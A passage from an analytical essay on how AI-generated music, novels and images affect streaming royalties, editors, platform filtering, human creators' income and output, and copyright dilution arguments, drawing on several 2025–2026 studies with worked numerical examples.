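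AI does better at a more modest level of success. Wu and colleagues call an AI track a hit if it gets at least 6,000 plays a month, enough to earn about $200 a year. In the latest month they studied, AI artists released 8,475 such tracks, while human artists had averaged about 72,000 a month in late 2025. That means AI supplied roughly one in ten of the new songs at this level. Some people evidently like these songs, unless bots account for the plays. The researchers suspect bots are behind some slop artists' plays but couldn't check.

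None of these figures directly measures whether excellent songs go unheard. That would require tracking good new songs by unknown musicians and comparing how long they took to find an audience before and after the surge in AI-made songs. Their chances of finding an audience could fall without it showing up in the totals, because most listening goes to artists people already know.

### Why half the uploads need not take half the money

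Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay royalties from a shared pool, divided by share of streams. Artists' groups complain that AI music dilutes this pool, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*. The amount of dilution depends on how often AI tracks are played, not on how many there are.

Suppose a service has $1 million to pay out for 100 million streams in a month, or one cent per stream. Half of new uploads are AI-made, but AI tracks get only 2 million streams. If the service pays for every stream, AI tracks earn $20,000 and human musicians share $980,000.

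Now suppose the service finds that 85% of the AI streams are fraudulent and refuses to pay for them. That removes 1.7 million streams and leaves 98.3 million, of which 300,000 are real plays of AI music. The AI share falls to 0.3%, or about $3,050, and human musicians get the remaining $996,950.

The result for Spotify is similar. Wu and colleagues estimated from play counts that AI tracks earned about 0.3% of its royalties from January to May 2026, or about $13.4 million. They had to assume a play earns the same in every country. Spotify pays nothing for a track with fewer than 1,000 plays in the past year, so most AI tracks earn nothing.

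Even if people played new AI songs as often as new human ones, AI songs would earn less than half of streaming royalties, because much listening goes to older music. If songs from the past year received a quarter of all streams, and AI songs received half of those, AI songs would earn one-eighth of the money. Human musicians would notice that loss, but it would be much smaller than one would expect from the upload figures.

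The uploads continue because tracks cost so little to make that a rare success can pay for thousands of failures. Spotify's catalogue has about 9.5 million AI tracks, so $13.4 million averages roughly $1.40 per track over five months. Wu and colleagues estimate that making and releasing a track in bulk costs about two cents. Most tracks earn nothing, and slop artists probably earn less per track than other AI artists do.

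### Editors who read what strangers send

The volume of AI-made work affects editors more directly than listeners, because someone has to open each submission. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* takes submissions from anyone and pays for the stories it publishes. In less than three weeks in February 2023, it received about 500 AI-written stories and 700 others, and its editor, Neil Clarke, closed submissions. If each took five minutes to reject, the 500 AI-written stories would take about 42 hours.

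The magazine reopened the next month with a screening system that works somewhat like a spam filter, and it has continued to publish new fiction. It refuses stories written or developed with AI. The flood of submissions didn't stop a determined editor from finding stories, but it made finding them more work. Clarke had worried that magazines would respond with new barriers for unknown and foreign writers. An editor short of time could accept work only from previously published writers, or charge a fee for each submission. Either policy would reduce submissions but could exclude a newcomer who has written something excellent.

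Distributors, the companies that deliver independent musicians' songs to streaming services, do much less checking. Wu and colleagues sent 88 AI-generated songs to 11 distributors, five of which officially refused such music. Four of those five accepted every song. Only two of the 11 identified any of the songs as AI-made, and the companies gave other reasons for the 15 rejections. The streaming services then accepted nearly everything the distributors sent them. Listeners can therefore infer almost nothing about a song's origin or quality from the fact that it passed through a distributor.

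Book publishers select far more strictly, but they too can be unsure what they have bought. In March 2026 Hachette cancelled the American edition of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, over suspicions that AI had written parts of it. Some of the book's readers had raised these suspicions before Hachette acted. Ballard denied using AI and said that an acquaintance who had edited an earlier, self-published version had used it.

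The case shows why a publisher might fear a lemons problem. Readers pay more for a Hachette book than for an unknown e-book partly because they trust the publisher's choice. A publisher that seems unable to vouch for its authors risks losing that trust, and it could protect itself by publishing fewer writers it doesn't know. The case doesn't show that editors can no longer recognise good writing, and nobody knows whether this novel displaced a better one.

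Journalists can be fooled too. In May 2026, GQ interviewed Slime Dot, an R&B act with more than 100,000 monthly listeners on Spotify, who denied accusations of being an "AI artist". 404 Media's *Spotify's AI Problem Is So Bad Random People Are Stepping In* called the magazine credulous. Volunteers now run websites that list suspected AI acts, which critics and streaming services didn't need before.

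### When better AI would help

If congestion comes from poor work, better AI could relieve it. University of Florida's *“AI slop” hurts consumers and creators* (2026) describes an economic model, built by Tianxin Zou, Zijun Shi and Yue Wu, of a platform whose AI tools improve from poor to expert quality. In the model, poor tools let novices post a lot of barely acceptable work, which fills the recommendations and hides the work of professionals, so consumers and professionals both lose. With good tools, the novices' work is worth seeing and professionals can improve their own, so consumers and professionals can both gain.

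The effect can reverse as AI improves. Suppose a feed holds 100 professional videos, each worth 10 to a viewer, and the time spent watching one is worth 4. Viewers gain 6 per video. AI then lets novices add 300 videos worth 2 each. The average value drops to 4, the same as the value of the viewer's time, so some people leave. If better AI raises the novices' videos to 10 and the professionals' to 14, the average rises to 11 and viewers gain 7 per video, more than they did before AI.

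The professionals are less certain to gain. They still make only a quarter of the videos in the feed, so they gain only if the better feed attracts many more viewers or the platform learns to favour their work. We also can't infer much about the best videos from a higher average quality.

The model's pessimistic half assumes that viewers can't easily tell which work is professional. Zou says the problem would disappear if they could, because they would go straight to the professionals. Zou recommends that platforms label AI-made work. Music streaming partly fits this account. Listeners follow artists they know, and Spotify's recommendations mostly keep AI songs apart from human ones. This may be why listeners have seen less harm than the model's slop phase suggests.

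### Do filters and labels solve the problem?

The services have responded quite differently. The table draws on Houghton's *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (2026), Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* (2026) and Deezer's announcements.

| Service | Treatment of AI music |
|---|---|
| Bandcamp | Bans it |
| Tidal | Detects fully AI-generated tracks and pays them nothing |
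| Deezer | Detects and labels them, and keeps them out of recommendations |
| Spotify | Removes spam, labels artists who aren't real people and pays for legitimate plays |
| Apple Music | Relies on distributors to declare AI use |

Filters can relieve congestion even when they make mistakes. In the earlier example, AI lengthened a listener's search for a good song from 100 attempts to 182. If a filter hides 90% of the AI songs and wrongly hides 1% of the human ones, her search takes about 109 attempts. But the filter also hides 90 songs a day that she would have loved, nine of them human-made. For a culture that depends on a few exemplars, it matters a great deal which good songs are hidden.

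Deezer estimates that it wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human tracks as AI-made, or about nine a day at current volumes. The greater harm is to good AI music. Wendel reports that by August 2026 Deezer had kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations, whatever their quality. Before the end of the year, users will also be able to hide AI tracks from search. If the rival view is right that a few cheap attempts are excellent, this policy makes it unlikely that anyone will hear them.

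Deezer has also begun to delete AI tracks that nobody has played for six months. Since it doesn't recommend these tracks, a lack of plays is poor evidence that they are bad. Deleting them saves money on storage, and most are probably worthless. But later generations have sometimes rescued work that its first audience ignored, which is only possible if a copy survives.

Spotify judges tracks partly by how people react to them. In October 2026 it announced that it had removed more than 50 million tracks from its recommendations, equal to about a fifth of its catalogue. Paul (2026), in *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’*, reports that Spotify looked at what listeners skipped, ignored or asked not to hear. According to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026), it combines these reactions with upload patterns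 and several outside AI detectors because no single signal is reliable. Spotify also said it had deleted over 75 million tracks, but this may not be a new purge, since Wu and colleagues had already cited the same number from a 2025 announcement. The 75 million also covers spam in general, including duplicates and artificially short tracks.

A filter based on listeners' reactions comes closer to measuring quality than one that only detects AI. It could let a good AI song through and catch human-made spam. But listeners also skip music that seems strange or difficult at first, and ambitious work is more likely than most to seem that way. Spotify hasn't published how many of the 50 million tracks were by serious musicians, so nobody outside the company can tell how often the filter wrongly catches ambitious work.

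Spotify's incentives are mixed as well. Ingham quotes its co-chief executive Gustav Söderström telling investors that a fast-growing catalogue is good for Spotify "because it makes the recommendation problem even more important". Listeners who can't find music on their own depend more on the service. Spotify is also building an AI remix tool that another executive says could turn one song into 100,000. But Spotify will lose subscribers if its recommendations fill up with bad songs, so it has a strong reason to keep its filter working.

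Labels address the lemons problem if people can trust them. Most systems rely on uploaders to declare their use of AI. A song declared as AI-made can lose its place in recommendations, and in some experiments disclosure also made listeners less willing to hear the song again. Dishonest uploaders therefore have good reason not to disclose, and without reliable detection the system penalises only those who are honest.

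Spotify's "AI Persona" badge concerns only an artist's public identity and is "not about how the music was made", according to the company announcement quoted in NPR's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026). By default, Spotify won't recommend artists who carry the badge. Xania Monet, an invented singer whose songs have reached the Billboard charts, would seem to qualify, even though the Mississippi poet Telisha Jones writes the lyrics and turns them into songs with Suno. The badge would not apply to a real person who generated both words and music with one prompt and released the result under their own name.

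Another approach is to certify human artists. Spotify has verified 300,000 artists as real, identifiable people. Verification is harder to evade than AI detection, because an impostor has to invent a person and not just alter a sound file. But the verified artists are only about 2% of the 13.3 million human musicians whom Wu and colleagues counted. If listeners come to distrust unverified artists, newcomers who haven't yet been verified will be worse off than before.

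Wu and colleagues suggest making mass uploading more expensive, which would work even on songs that no detector can catch. Many distributors charge around $25 a year for unlimited releases. One distributor in the experiment instead charges $4.99 per song, well above the $1.40 the average AI track earned in five months. At that price, a spammer with 6,000 songs would pay about $30,000 a year, while a hobbyist who releases one song a month would pay about $60.

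## Do human makers lose income and leave?

Premise 4 is that AI-made work takes income and attention from human makers, who then leave or aim lower. AI songs have cost human musicians little so far, because streaming services pay by the play and few people play AI songs. But customers pay for AI-made books and pictures, so novelists and photographers may have more to lose. The best evidence on income comes from self-published novels and stock images. Newer human-written novels earn less on average than those of 2023, and human-made images sell less than they would have without AI. Images are the only market where researchers have found that people also produce less work.

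### How extra works dilute income

Dilution lowers the average revenue of a human-made work, which is

*r* = (1 − *s*)*R* / *N*,

where *R* is the total that buyers spend, *s* is the share that goes to AI-made works, and *N* is the number of human-made works.

Suppose readers spend $1 million a year on 1,000 human-written novels, an average of $1,000 each. Then 1,000 AI-written novels are published and receive 10% of the spending. If total spending stays the same, the average human-written novel earns $900. If the AI novels attract new readers and total spending rises to $1.11 million, the average human-written novel still earns about $1,000.

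Now suppose that spending stays at $1 million, and that people also write 200 more novels than before. The average human-written novel then earns $750. Additional human-written novels also lower the average, so a fall in revenue per human-written book doesn't have to come from AI. AI novels can't directly take more money from human authors than readers spend on them, although they could do further harm by pushing down prices or making human-written novels harder to find.

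### Which novels sell

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, a July 2026 study by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Xinyue Liu, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon, follows 14,419 self-published novels in genres such as romance, crime and fantasy. The novels came out between January 2023 and March 2026, and the researchers drew them at random from novels that had at some point ranked among Amazon's top 1.5 million titles. One of the five largest publishers supplied daily sales data through June 2026.

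The researchers ran the full text of each novel through Pangram's detector, which labels short stretches of text as human-written or not. They called a novel's AI text "substantial" if the detector flagged more than 25% of these stretches. None of the novels disclosed AI use. The table covers pre-orders and the first 90 days on sale. It splits the "substantial" group in two, using the researchers' results for different cut-offs.

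| AI text in the novel | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue | Revenue per title (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 1.15 |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 0.95 |
| 25–50% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.84 |
| Over 50% | 15.0% | 7.9% | 7.1% | 0.47 |

Novels with more AI text earn less, but the drop is small until AI text makes up most of the book. An author who uses AI for a third of a novel earns only slightly less than average. The weak sales that critics associate with AI books occur mainly among novels written mostly by AI.

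Novels with substantial AI text make up 20% of all titles and only 10% of those in the top 5% by early sales. But their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. Their share of everything that genre readers buy must be lower, because the sample contains only books released since 2023.

A few of these novels sold very well. The most successful brought in $643,000 from 80,431 copies in its first year, before Amazon's commission. Eight titles under one pen name earned $1.7 million. A romance author known as Coral Hart reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies. So the largest successes didn't depend on releasing hundreds of books.

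However, of the 385 authors who released further novels with substantial AI text after their first, 287 published more per month than before. The most productive quarter of the group wrote about 60% of these later novels. These authors are human makers too, and some earn more than before, but Premise 4 is about the people who compete with them.

### Why the largest growth figures mislead

The study found that between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of novels released grew 38-fold and the number selling in a quarter grew 19-fold, while quarterly revenue grew only ninefold. At face value, average revenue per selling novel fell by more than half.

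But the sample includes only novels released since January 2023. The total for the first quarter covers three months of releases, and the total for early 2026 covers 39 months. If authors had released the same number of novels every quarter, the total would still have grown 13-fold. The 38-fold growth therefore means that authors released about three times as many novels in an average quarter as in the first one.

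The fall in revenue per selling novel has a similar problem, because novels earn most of their money soon after release. Suppose authors release 1,000 novels every quarter, and each earns $100 in its first quarter and $20 in every later one. By the thirteenth quarter, 13,000 novels are on sale and together earn $340,000, or about $26 each, down from $100 each in the first quarter. The number of titles has grown 13-fold and total revenue only 3.4-fold, even though each novel earns as much as earlier ones did at the same age.

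The rankings also depend on the growing sample. In each genre and week, the researchers ranked the sampled novels by their position on Amazon and took the top 25. Novels with no AI text went from holding nearly all of these places to holding about 60%. This ranking covers only the sampled novels, not Amazon's full list, so a novel can enter the top 25 much more easily when the sample is small. The decline shows that novels with AI text compete with the better-selling part of the sample, but not how many bestsellers they displace.

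### What launch sales show

Comparing early sales avoids most of these problems. For each novel, the researchers added up revenue from pre-orders and the first 90 days on sale, so a novel from 2023 had no more time to sell than one from 2025. They left out novels that sold no copies.

Average launch revenue fell between 2023 and 2025 in six of the eight genres. The average for novels with no AI text fell in seven genres, so the decline wasn't only due to unpopular AI novels lowering the average.

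The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, which the study treats as one genre. AI text appeared latest and was least common in this genre, where launch revenue rose by 21% for all novels and by 35% for those with no AI text. The researchers argue that AI is the more likely cause of the decline in other genres, because a general slump in self-publishing would have affected this one too.

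This is a reasonable inference, but it depends heavily on one genre. Fantasy or horror could have become more popular, raising revenue there regardless of AI. Dilution alone also doesn't easily explain the timing. Revenue per novel rose in 2024 for books with and without AI text, even though AI text was already spreading, and then fell in 2025. Something else must have affected revenue in at least one of those years.

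The group of authors who write without AI may also have changed. Suppose three authors earn $1,000, $500 and $300 per novel without AI. If the most successful starts using AI, the average for novels written without it falls from $600 to $400, although nobody earns less. The average would also fall if many inexperienced people began writing novels without AI. Reimers and Waldfogel found that successful authors were the least likely to adopt AI, which makes the first explanation less likely. To rule out both, researchers would have to follow the same authors' earnings over several years.

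The study's other comparison between genres is weaker evidence. In the genres and months with the least AI text, novels without AI text held about 88% of the top-25 places, compared with 63% where AI text was most common. Some of this gap would appear even if no other author lost revenue, because novels with AI text will usually hold more of the 25 places when they form a larger part of a genre.

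The researchers accept that all these comparisons show association, not cause, though elsewhere in the paper they write of AI's "depressive effect" on sales of human-written books. They could not control which genres AI novels were published in. Producers of AI novels choose the genre, and whatever attracts them to it, such as a demand for familiar plots, might also affect how much its authors earn. The decline in launch revenue is good evidence that newer human-written novels earn less on average, but weaker evidence that AI is responsible.

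### How subscriptions affect the count

Many genre readers subscribe to Amazon's Kindle Unlimited, which lets them borrow any number of enrolled books for a monthly fee. Subscribers risk only their time when they try an unknown author, so AI novels might do better there.

The results fit this expectation. Novels with no AI text lead those with substantial AI text by less in genres where more titles are in Kindle Unlimited. The gap is 8.5 percentage points smaller in share of sales and 8.4 points smaller in share of revenue. But the researchers compared only the genres with the most and the fewest subscription titles, out of eight, so each group contains only a few genres, and those genres differ in many other ways.

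Subscriptions also make the revenue figures less certain. The sales data don't separate subscription reading from ordinary purchases, which suggests they combine the two. The researchers calculated revenue by multiplying units by price. If a borrowed $5 novel counts as a unit, the study records $5 of revenue, although the subscriber paid nothing extra and the author's earnings depend on how many pages people read.

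Suppose 60 people buy a $5 novel and 40 borrow it through a subscription. Two years later, a similar novel has 40 buyers and 60 borrowers. If the data count every borrower as a sale, recorded revenue is $500 both times, even if authors earn much less from a borrower than from a buyer. If the data leave out borrowers, recorded revenue falls from $300 to $200, although both novels have 100 readers. A shift towards subscriptions could therefore hide a real loss of income or exaggerate one. The study's figures are a better measure of what consumers would spend at list prices than of what authors earn.

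### What successful AI novels borrow

The researchers also asked whether successful AI novels use unusual phrases from existing books. They looked for phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes of Google Books and nowhere in a very large snapshot of the web. One example is "my stomach flip-flopping like a fish out of water".

Among the 50 highest-earning novels with substantial AI text, such phrases covered 45.0% of the words, compared with 37.7% in the 50 highest-earning novels with none. Among the top 200 in each group, the gap was about four points. Within the AI group, the phrases covered 7.6 points more of the words, on average, in novels that earned ten times as much. The researchers found no clear link between the phrases and revenue among the other novels, but it is uncertain whether the relationship differs between the two groups.

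Nearly all genre bestsellers seem to share many phrases with other books. Shared phrases covered only 19.1% of the words in 200 novels that had won or been nominated for major literary awards. The difference between literary and genre fiction is therefore several times larger than the difference between genre novels with and without AI text.

This overlap doesn't prove copying, because the measure adds up phrases from many books and can't trace a passage to any one of them. The researchers also note that a rare phrase wasn't necessarily written by a person, so some matches could come from other AI-written books. The result is a reason to look more closely at how AI novels compete, but it doesn't show that they succeeded at the expense of particular authors.

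### A better test in stock images

Stock images are photographs and illustrations that businesses, bloggers and journalists license for articles, adverts and brochures. In December 2022, one of the largest stock-image platforms announced that it would allow artists to sell AI-made images if they labelled them. It kept AI images out of its editorial section, which includes pictures of real brands, so Goldberg and Lam used that section as a control group.

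Goldberg and Lam followed 1,841 search keywords, of which 395 were brand names such as Starbucks and the rest were ordinary terms such as "tennis ball". The keywords led to about 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists. Before the announcement, the numbers of images, artists and sales had moved similarly for both kinds of keyword. They therefore assumed that this would have continued without AI.

Suppose that before the change, artists upload 100 tennis-ball images and 100 Starbucks images a month. Afterwards they upload 90 human-made tennis-ball images and 105 Starbucks images. Tennis-ball images have fallen by 10%, but without AI they would presumably have risen to 105 too, so the estimated effect of AI is a fall of about 14%. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The book study had no comparable group of genres closed to AI.

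*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gives newer estimates from the same joint project. The table compares them with the main estimates from the 2025 version, converted from logarithms into percentages.

| Effect of allowing AI images | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| All new images | +119% | +136% |
| All active artists | +89% | +47% |
| Non-AI images | −20% | −15% |
| Active non-AI artists | −22% | −29% |
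| All sales | +48% | +82% |
| Non-AI sales | −32% | −28% |
| Quality of all new images | +0.9% | +10% |
| Quality of new non-AI images | +0.2% | +2% |

The 2025 introduction and Waikar's (2025) *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* both gave the rises in images and sales as 78% and 39%. These figures are logarithmic changes misreported as percentages. A logarithmic change of 0.786 is a rise of 119%, so the newer estimate of 136% is a much smaller revision than it appears.

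Both versions find that AI enlarged the market but human-made images lost sales. The platform charges the same for every image, so artists couldn't respond by cutting prices. Each human-made image also became slightly less likely to sell. This suggests that sales fell because customers chose AI images over photographs, not only because fewer photographs were on offer.

This is the strongest evidence for premise 4, because it compares human makers who faced AI competition with a group that mostly didn't. But the method can overestimate how many artists left if some switched from ordinary keywords to brand keywords. Suppose each group started with 100 artists, and ten switched from tennis balls to brand photographs. The ordinary keywords would then have 90 artists and the brand keywords 110, so the method would estimate a loss of 18%, although nobody had left the platform. Goldberg and Lam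 checked for this by comparing ordinary keywords with brand keywords whose images looked very different, and got broadly similar results.

### Who left and who stayed

By a rough calculation from the 2026 estimates, the remaining non-AI artists are uploading more work for about the same number of sales. There are 29% fewer of them, and they make 15% fewer images in total, so each makes about 20% more than the old average. Their combined sales are 28% lower, so each sells about as many images as the old average.

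These averages probably understate the loss to the artists who stayed, because those who left seem to have been less successful. If the departing artists had made 10% of sales, the remaining artists' sales would have fallen from 90% of the old total to 72%, a drop of one-fifth.

The number of people who gave up altogether is less certain, because Goldberg and Lam counted the artists who uploaded a non-AI image under a given keyword in a given month. A photographer who switched to AI would disappear from this count while still earning money on the platform. A photographer who switched from tennis balls to golf clubs would disappear from the count for the first keyword but be added to the count for the second.

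Many artists also stopped uploading before they faced much competition. The platform announced its new rules six months before they took effect. According to the 2025 version, the number of non-AI artists fell by 16% during those six months, and the total decline eventually reached 22%. Some artists may have expected their income to fall, and others may have left in protest. Competition for sales can't explain these early departures, although it may explain why the artists didn't come back.

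In Waikar's article, Goldberg was fairly relaxed about the departures, saying that "the good ones stay and the bad ones leave". The rise in the quality of non-AI images partly supports this. But the 2025 version measured quality as an image's likelihood of selling, predicted by a model trained on earlier sales. Given one image that had sold and one that hadn't, the model picked the one that had sold about 72% of the time. It gives higher scores to images that resemble past successes, so it could easily give an unconventional photograph a low score.

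The artists who left may also have included beginners. If so, the average quality of human-made images would rise now, but fewer people would get the paid practice that Bertram thinks future artists need. Neither version reports how long the departing artists had been working.

The two versions differ most on variety. The 2025 version found that AI images increased it because they were unlike the images already on the platform. The 2026 version adds that the AI images are very similar to one another, which may limit their value. Both findings can be true. Suppose a platform has 1,000 fairly similar photographs of tennis balls, and AI adds 1,000 pictures of glowing tennis balls in space. A measure of how much the new pictures differ from the old photographs would show a large gain in variety, even though customers have gained only one new kind of picture.

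The 2026 version also finds that the remaining human production moved out of crowded areas and into niches. This could preserve some human income and make the market more varied. But AI may soon fill the niches too. In 2025, Goldberg and Lam found that AI production grew fastest under keywords with few existing images, and that it had almost completely taken over some of them.

Human-made images fell less under keywords that mostly return pictures of people (about 17%) than under other keywords (23%). The platform requires a signed release from anyone recognisable in a picture, which may be easier for a photographer with a real model to provide. Makridis (2026), in *Creative Work In The Age Of Generative AI*, argues that credible proof of origin becomes economically important if audiences value human-made work. Labels alone didn't prevent the losses here, since many buyers of stock images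 evidently chose not to filter out the AI ones.

### One AI tool, two results

Two studies of Japanese-style art show that the effect of AI depends on what artists sell. Both concern NovelAI's image generator, which came out on 3 October 2022 and produced far better anime pictures than earlier tools. Three days later, hackers leaked the model, letting people run it for free.

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studied Pixiv, a website where artists share illustrations and comics. The AI generator was good at single pictures but less able to keep a character consistent across the panels of a comic. By November 2022, AI had made about 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of comics. Kim and colleagues therefore compared illustrators with comic artists.

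Illustrators who didn't use AI uploaded 10.1% fewer posts than they otherwise would have. The drop was 14.3% among those who linked to websites where they sold their work, and it was especially large among the most productive 1%. Viewers also bookmarked each illustration less often. Most Pixiv artists don't sell the pictures they post there, but they use them to attract subscribers and commissions, so they can lose income when their pictures get less attention.

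Kim and colleagues also looked at which fictional worlds the artists drew. They measured each world's exposure to AI by dividing the number of AI pictures added after the launch by the number of human-made pictures posted before it. If Pokémon had 1,000 human-made pictures and AI users then added 300, its exposure would be 0.3. Artists who worked mainly on the more exposed worlds cut their uploads more than other artists did and lost more bookmarks. Fear of AI alone wouldn't produce this pattern, so direct competition probably played a part. The most exposed artists also began to draw a wider range of fictional worlds and avoided the subjects that AI users favoured, much as the remaining photographers moved into niches.

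The results were very different on a Chinese website where customers commission pictures from artists. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, compared anime characters with wallpaper designs, which the leaked model could not make well. They report that prices for anime characters fell by 64%, but orders rose by 121% and total revenue by 56%.

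These figures are consistent if they are logarithmic changes, which would mean that prices fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75%. They can't all be ordinary percentages, because 121% more orders at a 64% lower price would reduce revenue by about 20%.

Artists who joined before the leak won 97% of the later orders. The low prices suggest that many of them were using AI, whereas fewer than 0.5% of established artists on Pixiv used it. Nearly all the growth came from cheap personal commissions, while commercial orders held roughly steady. Many customers apparently wanted a picture of a character but had been unwilling to pay the old price. This is the unmet demand that Kommers and colleagues describe.

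So established artists can gain from AI when they use it themselves and control access to the customers. But the Chinese data end in February 2023, less than five months after the leak. Customers in 2026 can describe a character to a much better model and may no longer need to commission anyone. The study also doesn't show how the extra revenue was divided among artists, or whether those who refused to use AI lost work.

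### Why human output fell in images but not in books

The number of new books without AI text on Amazon has not fallen, according to the estimates based on Reimers and Waldfogel's data. The stock-image platform, however, saw a drop in non-AI images. Part of this difference comes from how researchers measured it.

Goldberg and Lam estimated how many images people would have made without AI, while the book figures only compare one year with another. Books without AI text increased by about an eighth between 2022 and 2025. If they would have increased by a third without AI, there were about 16% fewer of them in 2025 than there would have been, which is similar to the loss in images. No group of Amazon categories is closed to AI, so there is no comparison group to show whether this happened.

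But the contrast between the markets is probably real, because AI can replace a stock photograph more easily than a novel by an author whom readers already follow. A business that needs a picture of a woman at a petrol station rarely minds who took it, while a novelist's fans want that novelist's next book.

Photographers can also respond faster than novelists. A photographer who expects low sales can stop uploading immediately, but a novelist who has already spent a year on a book will usually publish it anyway. Novels published in 2024 may reflect decisions writers made before they knew how AI would affect the market, so the number of books people write could still fall later.

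Many people also write novels without expecting to make much money, whereas stock photographers produce images mainly to sell them. On Pixiv, artists with links to commercial websites cut back more than others did, which gives some support to this explanation. If motives matter this much, competition from AI will first drive out people who make ordinary work for pay. Bertram expects these people to lose out, while hobbyists may continue much as before.

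### Why the two book studies find different AI shares

Reimers and Waldfogel found AI text in 53% of the e-books released in 2025, while the study of genre novels found substantial AI text in only 20%. Most of this gap disappears when the figures cover similar years and use similar definitions. Reimers and Waldfogel found AI text in about 40% of the e-books released from 2023 to 2025. The study of genre novels, which runs to March 2026, found at least some AI text in 37%.

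The remaining similarity is partly a coincidence, because the studies cover different books. Reimers and Waldfogel included travel guides and self-help, where AI has spread fastest. The study of novels left out those genres. It also left out titles that never ranked among Amazon's top 1.5 million, which removed many books that hardly anyone bought. AI text is probably more common in those books than in books that sell.

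Checking a whole novel can find AI text that a 1,000-word preview misses, but it also gives the detector more chances to make a mistake. If a human-written novel is split into 200 passages and the detector has a 0.04% chance of wrongly flagging each one, about 8% of such novels will have at least one false flag. The group with a little AI text may therefore include some entirely human novels, but errors this rare would almost never bring a novel's share of flagged text above 25%.

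### Market dilution in court

Dilution has become an argument in American copyright law, where authors have sued AI companies for copying their books to train models. The companies reply that the copying is fair use, which needs no permission. Courts weigh four factors to decide whether it is, including the effect on the market for the original work. They have usually looked for copies or close substitutes that take sales from a particular book. Market dilution is the broader theory that a model can harm the market by helping people produce huge numbers of competing works, even if none of them copies anything.

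In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria considered this theory of market dilution in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case 13 authors brought over the training of Meta's Llama models. He ruled for Meta because the authors had presented "no meaningful evidence on market dilution at all", as quoted in Barry Sookman's *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles* (2025). He wrote that they might have won with such evidence. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025) describes these remarks as dicta, meaning they weren't needed for the decision and don't bind other courts.

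Another judge in the same district had rejected the theory two days earlier in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. According to Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*, the judge compared it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works. The US Copyright Office, however, has endorsed the theory.

Higher courts have not yet settled the disagreement. In July 2026, Chhabria made the *Kadrey* plaintiffs wait to appeal until their case could go forward with others, according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Their request for an early appeal hadn't challenged the ruling on dilution. In October, a judge heard arguments about competing song lyrics in a case against Anthropic but made no ruling that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics*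 (2026). That month, in a case against OpenAI, the copyright scholar Matthew Sag argued against the dilution theory on the grounds that copyright gives rights to individuals and is a poor fit for "speculative collective harms" (*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, 2026).

Authors now have some of the evidence that was missing in *Kadrey*. The image study shows what happened when a platform began to sell AI images, and the book study shows what happened as AI novels spread. But neither shows how much less AI-made work there would have been if the companies had trained their models only on works they had permission to use.

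## Do makers aim lower?

Lost income harms culture mainly if it changes what people try to make. Some stock-image artists have left, while established authors release as many books without AI text as they did before. Neither fact shows whether the remaining makers now aim lower. The evidence on effort is more limited than the evidence on income, and much of it comes from experiments that lasted a few hours or less.

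### One ambitious book or twelve quick ones

Suppose a novelist can spend a year on one ambitious book or on twelve quick ones. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The ambitious book has a 5% chance of earning $800,000 and otherwise earns nothing, so its average return is $40,000. The quick books earn $3,000 each, or $36,000 in total. The table shows how various changes affect the choice.

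| Change | Ambitious work | Quick books | Pays better on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | $36,000 | Ambitious |
| Quick books earn a third less each | $40,000 | $24,000 | Ambitious |
| AI triples the number of quick books, and each earns half as much | $40,000 | $54,000 | Quick |
| The prize falls from $800,000 to $600,000 | $30,000 | $36,000 | Quick |
| The chance of winning it falls from 5% to 4% | $32,000 | $36,000 | Quick |
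| AI halves the time an ambitious book takes | $80,000 | $36,000 | Ambitious |

Dilution alone doesn't push novelists towards quick books. If it mainly lowers the revenue of ordinary titles, it makes the ambitious book relatively more attractive. AI makes quick books more attractive when the extra books a novelist can write more than make up for lower earnings on each one. Quick books also become more attractive if the prize shrinks, or if congestion makes readers less likely to find an excellent book. In this example, a 10% fall in either the prize or the chance of winning it makes the two choices equal.

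The evidence from e-books is mixed. Reimers and Waldfogel found no reliable change in the use of the top 200 books in each category, so the rewards for writing a top book may be unchanged, while launch revenue has fallen for most kinds of human-written genre novel. Together, these findings give authors a reason to aim higher. But some authors who use AI now release books much faster, which favours writing more books instead.

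The average return also doesn't show how risky ambitious work is. A novelist who writes an ambitious book every year for ten years has a 60% chance of earning nothing. She can accept that risk only if she has other income, such as a partner's salary, a teaching job or routine writing. If she loses the routine writing to AI, she may have to give up the ambitious book even though its average return hasn't changed.

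### What illustrators did when AI gave them a good start

In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) observed artists making a similar choice within hours. In the study, 219 professional and student artists each drew two illustrations for passages from well-known novels, with up to 150 minutes for each. Everyone drew the first without AI. For the second, 168 randomly chosen artists could use Tiamat, an AI image generator similar to Midjourney, and about four in five of them did. The other 51 again worked without it. Each artist received 100 yuan, and the eight best pictures in each round won prizes of 2,000 to 10,000 yuan.

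The artists filmed their screens or desks, and the researchers took a snapshot of each picture every 15 minutes. At least five expert judges scored each image out of 100 without knowing who had made it or whether AI had helped.

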